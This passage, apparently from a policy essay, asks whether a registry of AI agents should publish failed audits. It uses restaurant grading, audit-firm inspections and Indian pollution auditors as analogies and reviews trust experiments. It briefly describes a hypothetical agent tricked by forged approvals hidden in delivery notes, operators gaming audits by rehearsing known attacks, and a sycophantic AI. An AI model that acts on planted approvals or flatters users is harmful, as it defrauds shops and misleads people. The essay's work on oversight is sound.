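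Ho and his colleagues checked this by running the same analysis on other counties in Southern California, none of which had changed its grading. If the cards had caused the fall, those counties shouldn't have shown one, but they showed the same apparent effect.

This is strong evidence against the claim that grades kept a fifth of patients out of hospital. The cards could still have had a small health benefit, since normal variation in salmonella cases could easily hide one. The findings on scores and revenue aren't overturned either, so restaurants and diners may well have responded to the cards, but the hospital data no longer shows that anyone was healthier as a result.

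The episode is also a reason to be careful about crediting schemes that people introduce after a scandal or a run of bad luck. Things often improve afterwards anyway, and AI cheating rates were already falling before Gray Swan launched its tracker.

### New York's second chance

New York City has issued letter grades to restaurants since July 2010, and it gives them a second chance, which Los Angeles did not. Inspectors add points for violations, so a low score is good. A restaurant with 13 points or fewer gets an A, one with 14 to 27 a B, and one with 28 or more a C.

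A restaurant that scores in the A range on its first inspection gets its grade card immediately. Any other restaurant gets no new grade until an inspector makes a second unannounced visit, usually within weeks. If the second score is also outside the A range, the owner can display a "Grade Pending" card until a tribunal hears any challenge.

A restaurant that scores 20 points in April and 12 in May puts the same A on its door as one that scored 12 in April. The city also publishes the failing April score in its online inspection data, but few people choosing a restaurant from the street will look there.

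#### Cleaner kitchens?

*Impact of a Letter-Grade Program on Restaurant Sanitary Conditions and Diner Behavior in New York City* (Wong, McKelvey and colleagues, 2015) covered 43,448 restaurants. A restaurant was 35% more likely to score in the A range on an unannounced inspection three years after grading began than three years before it began. Restaurants also became more likely to have a qualified kitchen manager on site and less likely to have pests.

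Unannounced inspections strengthen the evidence, because an owner who expected a second visit might have cleaned the kitchen just for it. But the study came from the city's own health department, had no comparison city, and relied on scores from inspectors who knew that grades were at stake.

In *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections*, Firestone and Hedberg (2018) used an outcome that inspectors don't control. They reported that after grading began, salmonella infections in New York City fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of New York State. That supports the idea that the grades made food safer. But the same kind of comparison went wrong in Los Angeles, and other changes in New York City around 2010 could account for some of the decline.

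#### The pile at 13 points

An A requires 13 points or fewer, so a single point can decide whether a restaurant gets one. In 2014, the data analyst Ben Wellington plotted the city's scores on his blog *I Quant NY* and found a large number just inside the A range and far fewer at 14.

A restaurant owner can clean the kitchen but can't control whether the inspector ends up with 13 points or 14. The drop looks even odder because 14 should be a common score. The most serious type of violation adds at least seven points, so two of them at the minimum total exactly 14.

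The most likely explanation is that inspectors often overlook a small violation when a restaurant's score comes to 14 or 15. They may do this out of kindness, or to avoid a second visit and an argument. Tribunals can also reduce a score by dismissing violations, which would move some restaurants from just outside the A range into it.

Whatever its cause, the cluster of scores at 13 points, the highest score that still earns an A, makes grades less accurate. Two equally clean restaurants may get different grades because one inspector was more lenient. The cluster also hides some failures, because a restaurant that an inspector lets off with 13 points is never recorded as having missed an A. Publishing failures puts pressure on whoever decides what counts as one, and a certifier of AI agents with a pass mark and a paying customer would face the same pressure.

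Daniel Ho (2012) had already found a deeper problem with restaurant grades in *Fudging the Nudge*, a study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten places. In New York, a restaurant's score at one inspection predicted very little about its score at the next. In San Diego, nearly every restaurant had an A. The grades were therefore of little use to diners in either city. Ho also found that grading in New York diverted inspectors from more serious hazards to settling disputes over grades.

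#### Diners trusted the grades anyway

In the telephone surveys that Wong and colleagues reported, 91% of New Yorkers approved of the scheme and 88% took grades into account when deciding where to eat.

Customers also seem to have acted on the grades. *What a Difference a Grade Makes* (Rothbart, Schwartz and colleagues, 2019) found that, compared with a B, an A raised a restaurant's revenue and made it less likely to close, while a C lowered revenue and made closure more likely. Restaurants therefore have a financial reason to care about their grades.

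But the surveys measured approval and use, not whether people's trust matched conditions in the kitchens. If Ho is right that one score is a poor predictor of the next, diners relied on the grades too much. A registry could likewise become popular and influential while giving buyers a poor idea of which agents were safe.

### Audit firms and their twelve months

American audit firms, like New York restaurants, get time to improve before their worst inspection findings are published, but the firms get a year. The rule dates from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets. The Board inspects firms that audit more than 100 such companies every year, and other firms at least every three years.

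An inspection can find two kinds of fault, and the law treats them differently:

1. Inspectors examine some of the firm's audits, along with its system of quality control, such as how it trains staff, supervises them and checks their work.
2. The Board publishes the faults it found in particular audits. It names the audit firm but not the clients.
3. It sends its criticisms of the firm's quality control to the firm privately.
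4. The firm has twelve months from the date of the report to deal with those criticisms and show the Board what it has done.
5. If the Board is satisfied, the criticisms stay private permanently. If it isn't, it publishes them, though the firm can first ask the SEC to review the decision.

The distinction is sensible because a firm can't undo a bad audit that investors have already relied on, but it can improve its training. The threat of publication gives it a reason to do so quickly, while the promise of secrecy encourages it to admit the problem and work with the inspectors.

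The delay puts anyone choosing an auditor in the meantime at a disadvantage. Deloitte was the first of the four largest firms to have such criticisms published. The Board inspected the firm in 2007 and issued its report in May 2008, so the twelve months Deloitte had to fix the problems ended in May 2009. The Board also needed time to judge the repairs, and it didn't publish the criticisms until October 2011, almost two and a half years later. Until then, a company thinking of hiring Deloitte couldn't have known about them.

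If the Board publishes no criticisms of a firm's quality control, outsiders also can't tell whether inspectors had none, the firm fixed everything, or the Board hasn't decided yet. Because the repairs the Board accepts stay private, outsiders can't check whether any were superficial.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the Board and given its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped that provision, and the final law left both the Board and the twelve-month rule in place. The rule is part of the Act, so the Board can't change it without Congress.

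#### Did audit firms get better?

Carcello, Hollingsworth and Mastrolia (2011), in *The Effect of PCAOB Inspections on Big 4 Audit Quality*, found fewer signs of manipulated earnings among clients of the four largest audit firms after the PCAOB's first inspections, and fewer still after the second round. This suggests inspections improved audits, but it doesn't show how much the threat of publication contributed, because the firms also got expert feedback and knew that inspectors would return.

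More recent figures are less encouraging. The Board reported that auditors had failed to gather enough evidence in 34% of the audits it inspected in 2021, 40% in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The large firms had been through the repair process many times by then. However, the Board picks most audits because they look risky, so these percentages are a poor guide to the average audit, just as complaints would be a poor guide to the average AI agent.

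Some people at KPMG cared enough about inspection results to cheat. The firm hired former Board employees, and several of its senior staff used leaked lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. They could go back over those audits first, which would have improved the firm's inspection results without making its ordinary audits any better. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle an SEC case that covered the leaks and cheating on internal training exams.

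Other auditors avoided the inspections. DeFond and Lennox (*The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, 2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and that they tended to be worse than those that stayed. Their exit was probably good for investors. But an auditor had to give up its listed clients to escape inspection, whereas the operator of an AI agent can decline an outside audit and keep selling the agent.

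#### Clients and investors

Clients seem to notice when the Board publishes criticisms of a firm's quality control. Nagy (2014), in *PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation*, found that audit firms lost market share afterwards, so the threat behind the twelve-month rule is real.

Clients react less consistently to the part of the report that is always public. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found no sign that companies used the Board's reports to choose between auditors. Companies had paid more attention under the previous system, when audit firms reviewed each other and published an overall opinion, including any weaknesses in quality control. The old reviewers were less independent, but they told the public more about each firm as a whole.

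Serious findings can still have an effect. Abbott, Gunny and Zhang (2013), in *When the PCAOB Talks, Who Listens?*, studied small auditors that the PCAOB said had missed errors in their clients' accounts. These auditors' clients became more likely to switch to an auditor without such a finding. Companies may ignore a long list of technical faults but still act on one they understand.

For the audit inspections, unlike the drug and restaurant schemes, there is a measure of trust that doesn't rely on asking people. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) looked at how share prices moved when companies reported surprising profits or losses. Investors who don't believe a company's accounts have little reason to trade on them. After the Board's inspections began, prices reacted more strongly to surprises of the same size, so investors apparently found the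 accounts more credible.

The study measured the effect of the whole inspection scheme, which kept criticisms of quality control private as long as firms fixed the problems. Investors may have been reassured simply because someone independent had started checking. Their response shows that trust can rise while many failures stay hidden, but not whether publishing those failures would have raised it further or lowered it.

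## Do people trust more when they are shown a failure?

Seeing a serious failure probably doesn't increase people's trust. In most experiments, a certificate raises people's trust in an AI product and a bad grade lowers it. Admitting a small flaw can help a seller, but mainly with people who aren't paying much attention. It seems no one has published an experiment in which people saw failed audits alongside certificates.

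A fall in trust can still be a good result, because some buyers trust an agent more than they should.

### Warranted trust

A buyer who thinks an agent has an 87% chance of meeting the standard, when the true figure is 46%, trusts it too much. A published audit failure that lowers the buyer's estimate to 46% helps the buyer, even though a survey would record a loss of trust.

Rules on sponsored articles rely on the same idea. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, which combines 61 papers, found that disclosure made readers find the content less credible and resist persuasion more. Disclosure should have this effect, because readers who mistake an advert for independent journalism trust it too much.

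Buyers can also trust too little. If Fellgate has properly fixed its refund limit but shops still avoid its agent because of the failure in April, the shops miss out on a good agent and Fellgate loses sales it deserves.

Researchers can measure warranted trust by asking people to estimate the probability that each agent meets the standard, then comparing those estimates with the truth. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the person's estimate and o is 1 if the agent meets the standard and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

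In the 1,000-agent example with up to three attempts and no repairs, about 795 agents get certificates. Three kinds of reader would score as follows:

| What readers know about a certified agent | Their estimates | Average estimate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It passed, and they assume it was the first attempt | 87% for every agent | 87% | 0.199 |
| It passed, and they know how common retries are | 75% for every agent | 75% | 0.185 |
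| How many attempts it took | 87%, 46% or 10% | 75% | 0.131 |

Readers who see the number of attempts trust certified agents less on average than readers who assume the best, but their error is a third smaller. Readers who know only how common retries are have the right level of trust on average, but can't tell a good agent from a bad one. In a survey of average trust, the worst-informed readers would score highest and the other two groups would score the same.

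These readers do the arithmetic perfectly, which real people don't. Most experiments with real people have measured only whether trust rose or fell.

### What a certificate does to trust

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test, a survey of 302 Swiss adults. Participants each picked a high-stakes use of AI, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, and a low-stakes one, such as recommending music. They rated their trust in each from 0 to 100, learned about a certification label, and rated the same AI again as if it had the label. Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones.

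No comparison group gave two ratings without seeing a label, so some people may have raised their second rating because they guessed that the researchers expected it. The label was a real one run by a Swiss foundation, and applicants must fix any faults before they receive it. The label that raised people's trust could therefore have followed a failed first audit. In separate interviews with 12 people, some worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

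De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, supplied the missing comparison group by randomly assigning people to see a label or no label. They ran three experiments, with 128, 232 and 846 people, and the label raised trust in all three. The largest used a sample chosen to resemble the UK population. On a seven-point scale of competence and reliability, people rated a labelled system 5.06 on average and an unlabelled one 4.27.

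The label also lowered scores for other products. People who had been shown a labelled system gave a different, unlabelled system 3.92, compared with 4.21 from people who saw no labels. The unlabelled system was described as having no certificate, with no reason given.

That lower trust is warranted for an agent that failed an audit, but much less so for one whose operator never applied. Publishing failures would at least help readers distrust the right agents.

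Labels don't always raise trust. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on automated investment advice, cites studies from 2008 and 2024 that found no effect. People also disagree about who should issue labels. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), one person wanted a central body so that companies couldn't make up their own labels. Another was more relaxed about self-certification, as long as anyone could read the criteria and check the system against them.

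### Bad grades, bad performance and warnings

Unlike a certificate, a graded label can show a bad result. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products had a green, yellow or red light for trustworthiness, and others had no label. People trusted products with a green light most and those with a red light least, and their willingness to use the products followed the same order.

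Participants trusted unlabelled products about as much as those with yellow labels. *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025) describes the same result in an earlier experiment on data protection labels with 102 people. A company whose product would get a red label could therefore gain trust by leaving the label off, much as an operator gains by keeping a failed audit private.

The grades changed people's opinion of the product but not of the brand. If that held for agents, a published failure would harm the agent's reputation more than the operator's. But the brands were invented and people saw each one with its label only once, which Pfeuffer says is rarely enough to change an opinion of a brand. The experiment also can't show whether people's trust was warranted, because the grades were random and the products didn't exist.

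OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a consultancy's summary of the research, describes another experiment, in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations and could see it make mistakes. Before using it, people trusted a certified system more than an uncertified one (3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant. Afterwards, their trust depended mainly on how well the system had worked. A certified system that performed badly fell further short of people's expectations, and this reduced their trust.

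That is a reason for certifiers to worry about false passes. But the certificate also made people more likely to follow an unreliable system's advice when it was correct, so it didn't only mislead them.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people and an AI system that tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. Warnings about this tendency reduced people's stated trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and did little to stop the AI's advice from swaying them.

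Other warnings have worked better. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments, set in a medical context, in which warnings reduced the bias people picked up from a faulty AI. A shop owner might report less trust in Fellgate's agent and still buy it, so researchers need to measure choices as well as ratings.

### When admitting a weakness helps

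Advertisers sometimes mention a drawback of their own product to seem more honest. *Two-Sided Advertising* (Eisend, 2006) combined the results of many experiments and found that admitting a drawback made advertisers more credible on average. The effect on persuasion depended partly on how much negative information the advert contained and how important that information was. These adverts usually praise the product for what matters most and admit a weakness in something else.

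*When Blemishing Leads to Blossoming* (Ein-Gar, Shiv and Tormala, 2012) reports studies of when a small flaw makes a product more attractive. In one study, 141 people read about hiking boots. Half read that the boots came in many colours, and half that they came in only two. Some also had to keep track of how often they looked away from the screen, which distracted them. In another study, the researchers offered chocolate bars to 235 students, some of whom were about to take an exam, and told half of the students that the bar was slightly broken.

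| Group | Good points only | Good points and a small flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Boots: distracted readers' interest in buying, out of 7 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Boots: attentive readers' interest in buying, out of 7 | 4.24 | 3.36 |
| Chocolate: bars bought per student before an exam | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Chocolate: bars bought per student walking on campus | 0.43 | 0.25 |

The flaw helped when people were distracted but hurt when they were attentive. Ein-Gar and colleagues suggest that distracted people form a good first impression, and that a small flaw makes them think back to the good points and value them more. This fits a later study of 136 people, in which distracted readers liked the boots better when a picture of a damaged shoebox came after the good points than before them. The samples were small, and most of the differences in the table are close to the usual threshold for statistical significance,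 so the effect needs more testing.

Shiv told Stanford GSB that the flaw has to be minor, but an agent that pays out £480 on forged approvals has a serious fault. A company choosing an agent for its customers should also be reading carefully. Both points suggest that Fellgate's failure would put buyers off. If a trivial flaw made hasty readers trust an agent more, the extra trust wouldn't be warranted, because the flaw isn't evidence that the agent is good.

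### Volunteering a failure or having it published

The advertisers in these experiments chose to mention the drawback. Operators have no such choice if a registry publishes every first audit, so readers have less reason to credit operators with honesty. But an operator could still tell its customers about a failure before the registry publishes it. Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993) tested a similar tactic on mock jurors in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* and found that a damaging fact did less harm to one side's case if that side's own lawyer revealed it first.

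Disclosure can also reduce trust. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 people, on how disclosing the use of AI for work affects trust. Participants had less trust in people who disclosed it, whether those people were supervisors, subordinates or professors. Neither different wording nor compulsory disclosure prevented this loss of trust. The loss was smaller among participants who liked technology, but still present.

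Those results concern trust in people who disclose that they used AI. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to doubts about whether using AI was a legitimate way to do the work. A failed audit raises doubts about whether the agent is safe, so the loss could be much larger or smaller.

Their findings on exposure may apply more directly. In an article for the University of Arizona, they write that someone who stays silent and is found out loses even more trust than someone who discloses. Fellgate would therefore do best to announce its failure early if it expected exposure, and otherwise to keep quiet. A registry that publishes every first audit makes exposure certain, so operators have a good reason to disclose a failure before the registry does.

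### Failures followed by a fix

Fellgate's entry would also show a repair and a successful second audit. Whether that restores trust may depend on the kind of evidence readers get. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) asked people to find camouflaged soldiers in photographs with help from an automated aid. People who saw the aid make mistakes came to distrust it, even when it was reliable. Explaining why the aid might make mistakes raised their trust, including when that trust was unwarranted.

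An operator's account of its repair could have the same effect. "We have moved the refund limit into the payment system" sounds reassuring whether or not the new limit works. To produce warranted trust, a registry should therefore show the result of the second audit next to the explanation.

Good behaviour over time can repair trust too. In *Promises and Lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) had people decide repeatedly whether to entrust money to a partner who at first treated them badly. Trust recovered after the partner behaved well for several rounds, and a promise to change sped up the recovery. If the partner had also lied to them, trust never fully recovered, even after an apology, a promise and consistent good behaviour.

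This matters for self-certification because Fellgate publicly declared in January that its agent never exceeded the refund limit. Readers who see the April failure next to that declaration may conclude that Fellgate made a mistake or that it lied. The experiment suggests that the belief that Fellgate lied would be much harder to undo. A registry could help by stating what testing the operator did before certifying its own agent.

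*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) found a similar difference when people judged a job applicant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology repaired trust better than a denial if the applicant was accused of incompetence, while a denial worked better if the applicant was accused of dishonesty. But when evidence of guilt emerged later, applicants who had apologised were trusted more than those who had denied it. An operator whose audit report is about to become public should therefore not deny the fault.

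### The experiment nobody has run

These studies come close to the question from different directions, but none of them tests it:

| Study | What people judged | The bad news | How serious it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfeuffer | An AI product and its brand | A red light | Unspecified |
| OwnYourAI's summary | An AI product | Mistakes during use | Serious in real life, harmless in the experiment |
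| *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* | An AI system | A warning about flattery | A general tendency to mislead |
| Ein-Gar and colleagues | An ordinary product | A drawback | Minor |
| Schilke and Reimann | The person disclosing | Use of AI | Not a safety fault |
| Schweitzer and colleagues | A partner in a money game | Selfishness, sometimes with a lie | A breach of trust over small sums |

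None of them measured trust in a certifying scheme after it had reported failures. A direct test could work like this:

1. Researchers collect 20 customer-service agents and test each one at length, in private, to establish whether it meets a standard.
2. The operators certify their own agents, and most of the agents then go through an ordinary audit that sometimes makes mistakes. Some of those that fail get a proper repair, some get a superficial one, and all the repaired agents go through a second audit.
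3. The researchers recruit 1,200 people who buy software for small companies and divide them at random into three groups. Everyone sees registry entries for the same 20 agents.
4. One group sees only passes and self-certifications. Another also sees the share of first audits that ended in failure. The third sees each agent's full history, including what went wrong, the repair and the second result.
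5. Each person estimates the chance that each agent meets the standard, then chooses one to buy. People earn a bonus for accurate estimates and another if the agent they chose meets the standard.

The main result would be each group's Brier score, calculated separately for certified and self-certified agents. With 400 people in each group, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, which is slightly larger than the effect of the warning labels. A larger set of agents would make it safer to apply the results to other agents.

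The researchers should also ask separately about trust in the agent, the operator and the certifier. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) describes an experiment in which an adviser makes errors that are corrected before they affect the final result. Its hypothesis was that visible checking by an AI would shift some of the credit from the adviser to the AI, or to the two as a team. Publishing a failure could similarly make people trust Fellgate less and the certifier more. A fourth group could read the same histories on the operators' own websites, to test how much it matters that an operator volunteers a failure.

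If the people who saw full histories trusted the agents less on average but had better Brier scores, publication would have made their trust more warranted. If they rejected every agent with a failure, including those that had been properly repaired, publication would have replaced too much trust with too little. If they did no better than the people who saw only the overall failure rate, improving buyers' judgment would give a registry little reason to name the agents that failed.

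## What are the objections to naming agents that fail, and can publication rules meet them?

Publication rules can meet most of the objections to naming agents that fail. For example, a retest can clear a sound agent that failed by bad luck, and delaying publication can keep attackers from learning of a weakness before it is repaired. Two objections are harder to meet. Operators may avoid audits altogether, and no publication rule can stop them while audits are voluntary. Auditors who depend on operators for business may also start failing fewer agents. An experiment with Indian factories suggests that changing who chooses and pays the auditor would greatly reduce the second problem.

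### Operators may avoid audits or rehearse for them

An operator that fears a public failure can skip the audit and keep selling a self-certified agent. In Farhi, Lerner and Tirole's model, sellers similarly avoid the demanding certifier when rejections are published.

Some avoidance might be worth accepting if publicity leads to more repairs. Suppose 500 operators apply for an audit and 200 of their agents are unsound. With the error rates from the earlier examples, the audit fails 160 of the unsound agents. If failures stay private and operators repair half of the 160, customers get 80 repaired agents. If publicity raised the share repaired to 75%, a third of the operators could drop out and customers would still get 80. If publicity had no effect on repairs, customers would get fewer repaired agents as operators dropped out.

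Nobody has measured either effect for AI agents. The calculation is also biased in favor of publication, because it assumes that the operators who leave have average agents, although those with weak agents have the most reason to leave.

A registry can make audits harder to avoid by listing self-certified agents only if their operators accept random audits. It can also list each audit as soon as the operator signs up, so that nobody can withdraw unnoticed after poor test results. Neither rule affects operators that stay off the registry, and only customers, insurers or a law can put pressure on them.

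Private rehearsals are less of a problem, and often good. If Fellgate had hired a tester in February and fixed its refund limit before the April audit, its customers would have had a safer agent two months earlier. Only readers trying to work out how reliable the January self-certification was would have been worse off.

Rehearsing for an audit does harm when the operator learns which attacks to expect. An engineer who knows that the auditor hides forged approvals in delivery notes can make the agent ignore delivery notes, but leave it open to the same trick in an email. Auditors should keep some attacks secret and change them often, and a firm that sells rehearsals shouldn't run the official audit. The registry could also ask for a signed list of earlier outside tests, much as EU applicants must declare that they haven't applied to another certifier. Some operators would lie, but they would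 risk more by signing a false list than by saying nothing.

### Auditors may become more lenient

Publication makes a failure more damaging, so operators will try harder to avoid one. An operator that chooses and pays its auditor can easily do that by hiring a lenient one. Even New York's restaurant inspectors, whom restaurants neither choose nor pay, seem to leniently give many kitchens 13 points, the most that still earns an A.

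In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

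The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system:

1. Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the result.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
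4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often only just below it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from using better firms. The plants cut their pollution in response, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

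The researchers tested the four changes only as a package, and they argue that each depends on the others. Without re-checks, for example, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor, and without random assignment, auditors would still gain customers by being lenient.

The experiment also provides no evidence about publicity, because the results went to a regulator that could fine or close a plant. About 70% of plants in each group submitted their audits, with no significant difference between groups, so stricter auditing didn't noticeably drive plants away. But a plant that skipped its audit risked losing its water and electricity, while an AI agent operator that skips one risks losing some customers at worst.

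A registry of agents could copy all four changes. Operators would pay a standard fee into a common fund, the registry would draw an accredited auditor by lot, and a second auditor would repeat a fifth of the audits. In Gujarat, pollution could change between visits. Repeat audits of agents should be easier because an operator can keep an exact copy of its agent as long as the supplier still offers the same model.

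Suppose an auditor gives false passes to ten agents a year. If a second auditor re-checks 20% of all audits and catches 80% of the unsound agents it tests, it has about an 83% chance of catching at least one of the ten. One false pass wouldn't prove leniency, since careful auditors make mistakes too, but the registry could compare auditors' records over several years.

### The White House Accord's missing rules for auditors

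The biggest AI developers are about to hire outside auditors with none of these protections in place. On 29 September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control for frontier models, which are the most capable ones:

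- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have promised to hire the auditor by 31 December, but they have set no date for the auditor to finish. Their minimum internal standards for safety controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so an auditor could start before there is a finished standard to check against. Each company also appears free to write its own standards, although all six agreed to meet regularly to work on common ones.

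The AI developers' promises are voluntary. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that the accord also names no auditors.

Auditors themselves have complained about this. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep their promise with audits of very different quality, and one of them might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN also calls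 for rules, partly to protect careful auditors from rivals who undercut them.

Both executives' firms sell audits, and Schellman's include AI audits, as Desai's article discloses. Rules about who qualifies would probably send business to established firms like these. The complaint is still fair, but the remedy may need to go further than the minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality reviews that Desai wants. Gujarat required qualified auditors, re-certified them every two years and limited them to three consecutive years at the same plant, but many of them still filed false reports.

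There may also be too few auditors. Illinois law now requires audits of AI developers, but Bramwell (2026) argues in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the profession the law describes doesn't exist.

As Mascellino describes it, the accord sends the auditor's findings to the board committee, and none of the four layers involves publishing them. A developer could fail its first audit without its customers hearing about it.

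#### How hard did the auditor look?

Even if a developer announced that it had passed, outsiders would need to know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers:

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system from the outside, and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
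| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of logs, internal safety documents, staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, and any process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware, and sites at short notice | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

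Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor. Some contributors work for organisations that sell certification, including AIUC, so they too have an interest in demand for audits.

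An agent like Fellgate's needs something far cheaper, but the levels point to a problem for any registry that names failures. A deeper audit finds more faults, so an operator that chose one would be more likely to fail in public than a rival that chose a shallower one. The registry should therefore show each audit's depth beside its result, and readers should compare failure rates only between audits of similar depth.

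### A sound agent may fail

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. In the example of 1,000 agents, 60 of the 380 that fail the first audit are sound. Naming all 380 in the registry would harm 60 operators who had done nothing wrong.

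If a different auditor tested each failed agent again, unchanged, only six of the 60 sound agents would fail a second time, along with 256 of the 320 unsound ones. If the registry named only agents that failed twice, about 2% of those named would be sound. But 64 unsound agents would pass the second audit and go unnamed, so it would be better to publish both results and label an agent "disputed" when they conflict.

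Some failures don't need a repeat audit. Fellgate's payment log shows that the agent sent money on a forged approval, and a clean run the next day wouldn't change that. An agent that does this once in a hundred runs is dangerous even if the other 99 are clean. For faults like these, someone only needs to confirm that the auditor set up the test correctly. A repeat audit is more useful when the result depends on judgment or the score was close to the pass mark.

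### Attackers may read the registry

If the registry had published the full findings in May, it would have told fraudsters how to steal from the shops that used Fellgate's agent, weeks before the repair was ready.

The registry can avoid guiding fraudsters to a fault by publishing the failure first and the details later. An entry reading "Failed, critical, payments" would warn a buyer and give a fraudster only a hint about where to look. If even that is too much, the registry can leave out the category, "payments", until the operator has repaired the fault. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar split for frontier audits, with a redacted version for the public and the full report for the company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators.

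Secrecy can hurt people too, because a shop that already uses the agent won't know to switch off automatic refunds unless somebody tells it about the fault. Fellgate should have to warn its existing customers privately as soon as it learns of the fault. If an operator never makes the repair, the registry should eventually publish the fault anyway, because attackers may find it on their own.

### Small developers may suffer more than known brands

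Buyers who know a company well have other reasons to trust it, so one bad result changes their minds less. Suppose buyers think that a famous company's agent has a 95% chance of being sound, and give Fellgate's 60%. With the same audit as before, a failure divides the odds by eight and a pass multiplies them by 4.5:

| | Before the audit | After a failure | After a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous company's agent | 95% | 70% | 99% |
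| Fellgate's agent | 60% | 16% | 87% |

After the same failure, Fellgate loses 44 percentage points and the famous company loses 25. But Fellgate also gains far more from a pass, 27 points compared with four. A registry that shows who passed the first time gives unknown companies a way to compete with famous ones. Whether the difference is fair depends on whether the famous company deserved its 95%.

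Fellgate may still be worse off in practice, because a large company can survive one failed product, while a small one may have nothing else to sell. There seems to be no evidence on whether published audit failures harm small AI developers more. Desai makes the related point that smaller firms will stay out of an assurance process they can't afford. Lower fees for small operators, as in the STAR scheme, would help with that. To limit the damage to reputation, the registry should show the severity of each fault and display a successful retest as prominently as the failure.

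### The failure may describe an agent that no longer exists

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that a certificate should lapse or drop to a lower level when the agent changes materially.

A pass should lapse when the agent changes, because a new model is a good reason to doubt the old result. A failure should stay on display until a retest, with the version number and a note that the agent has changed since. Switching models is poor evidence that anyone has fixed the fault, and if failures lapsed too, Fellgate could have cleared its record in May by switching to a new one.

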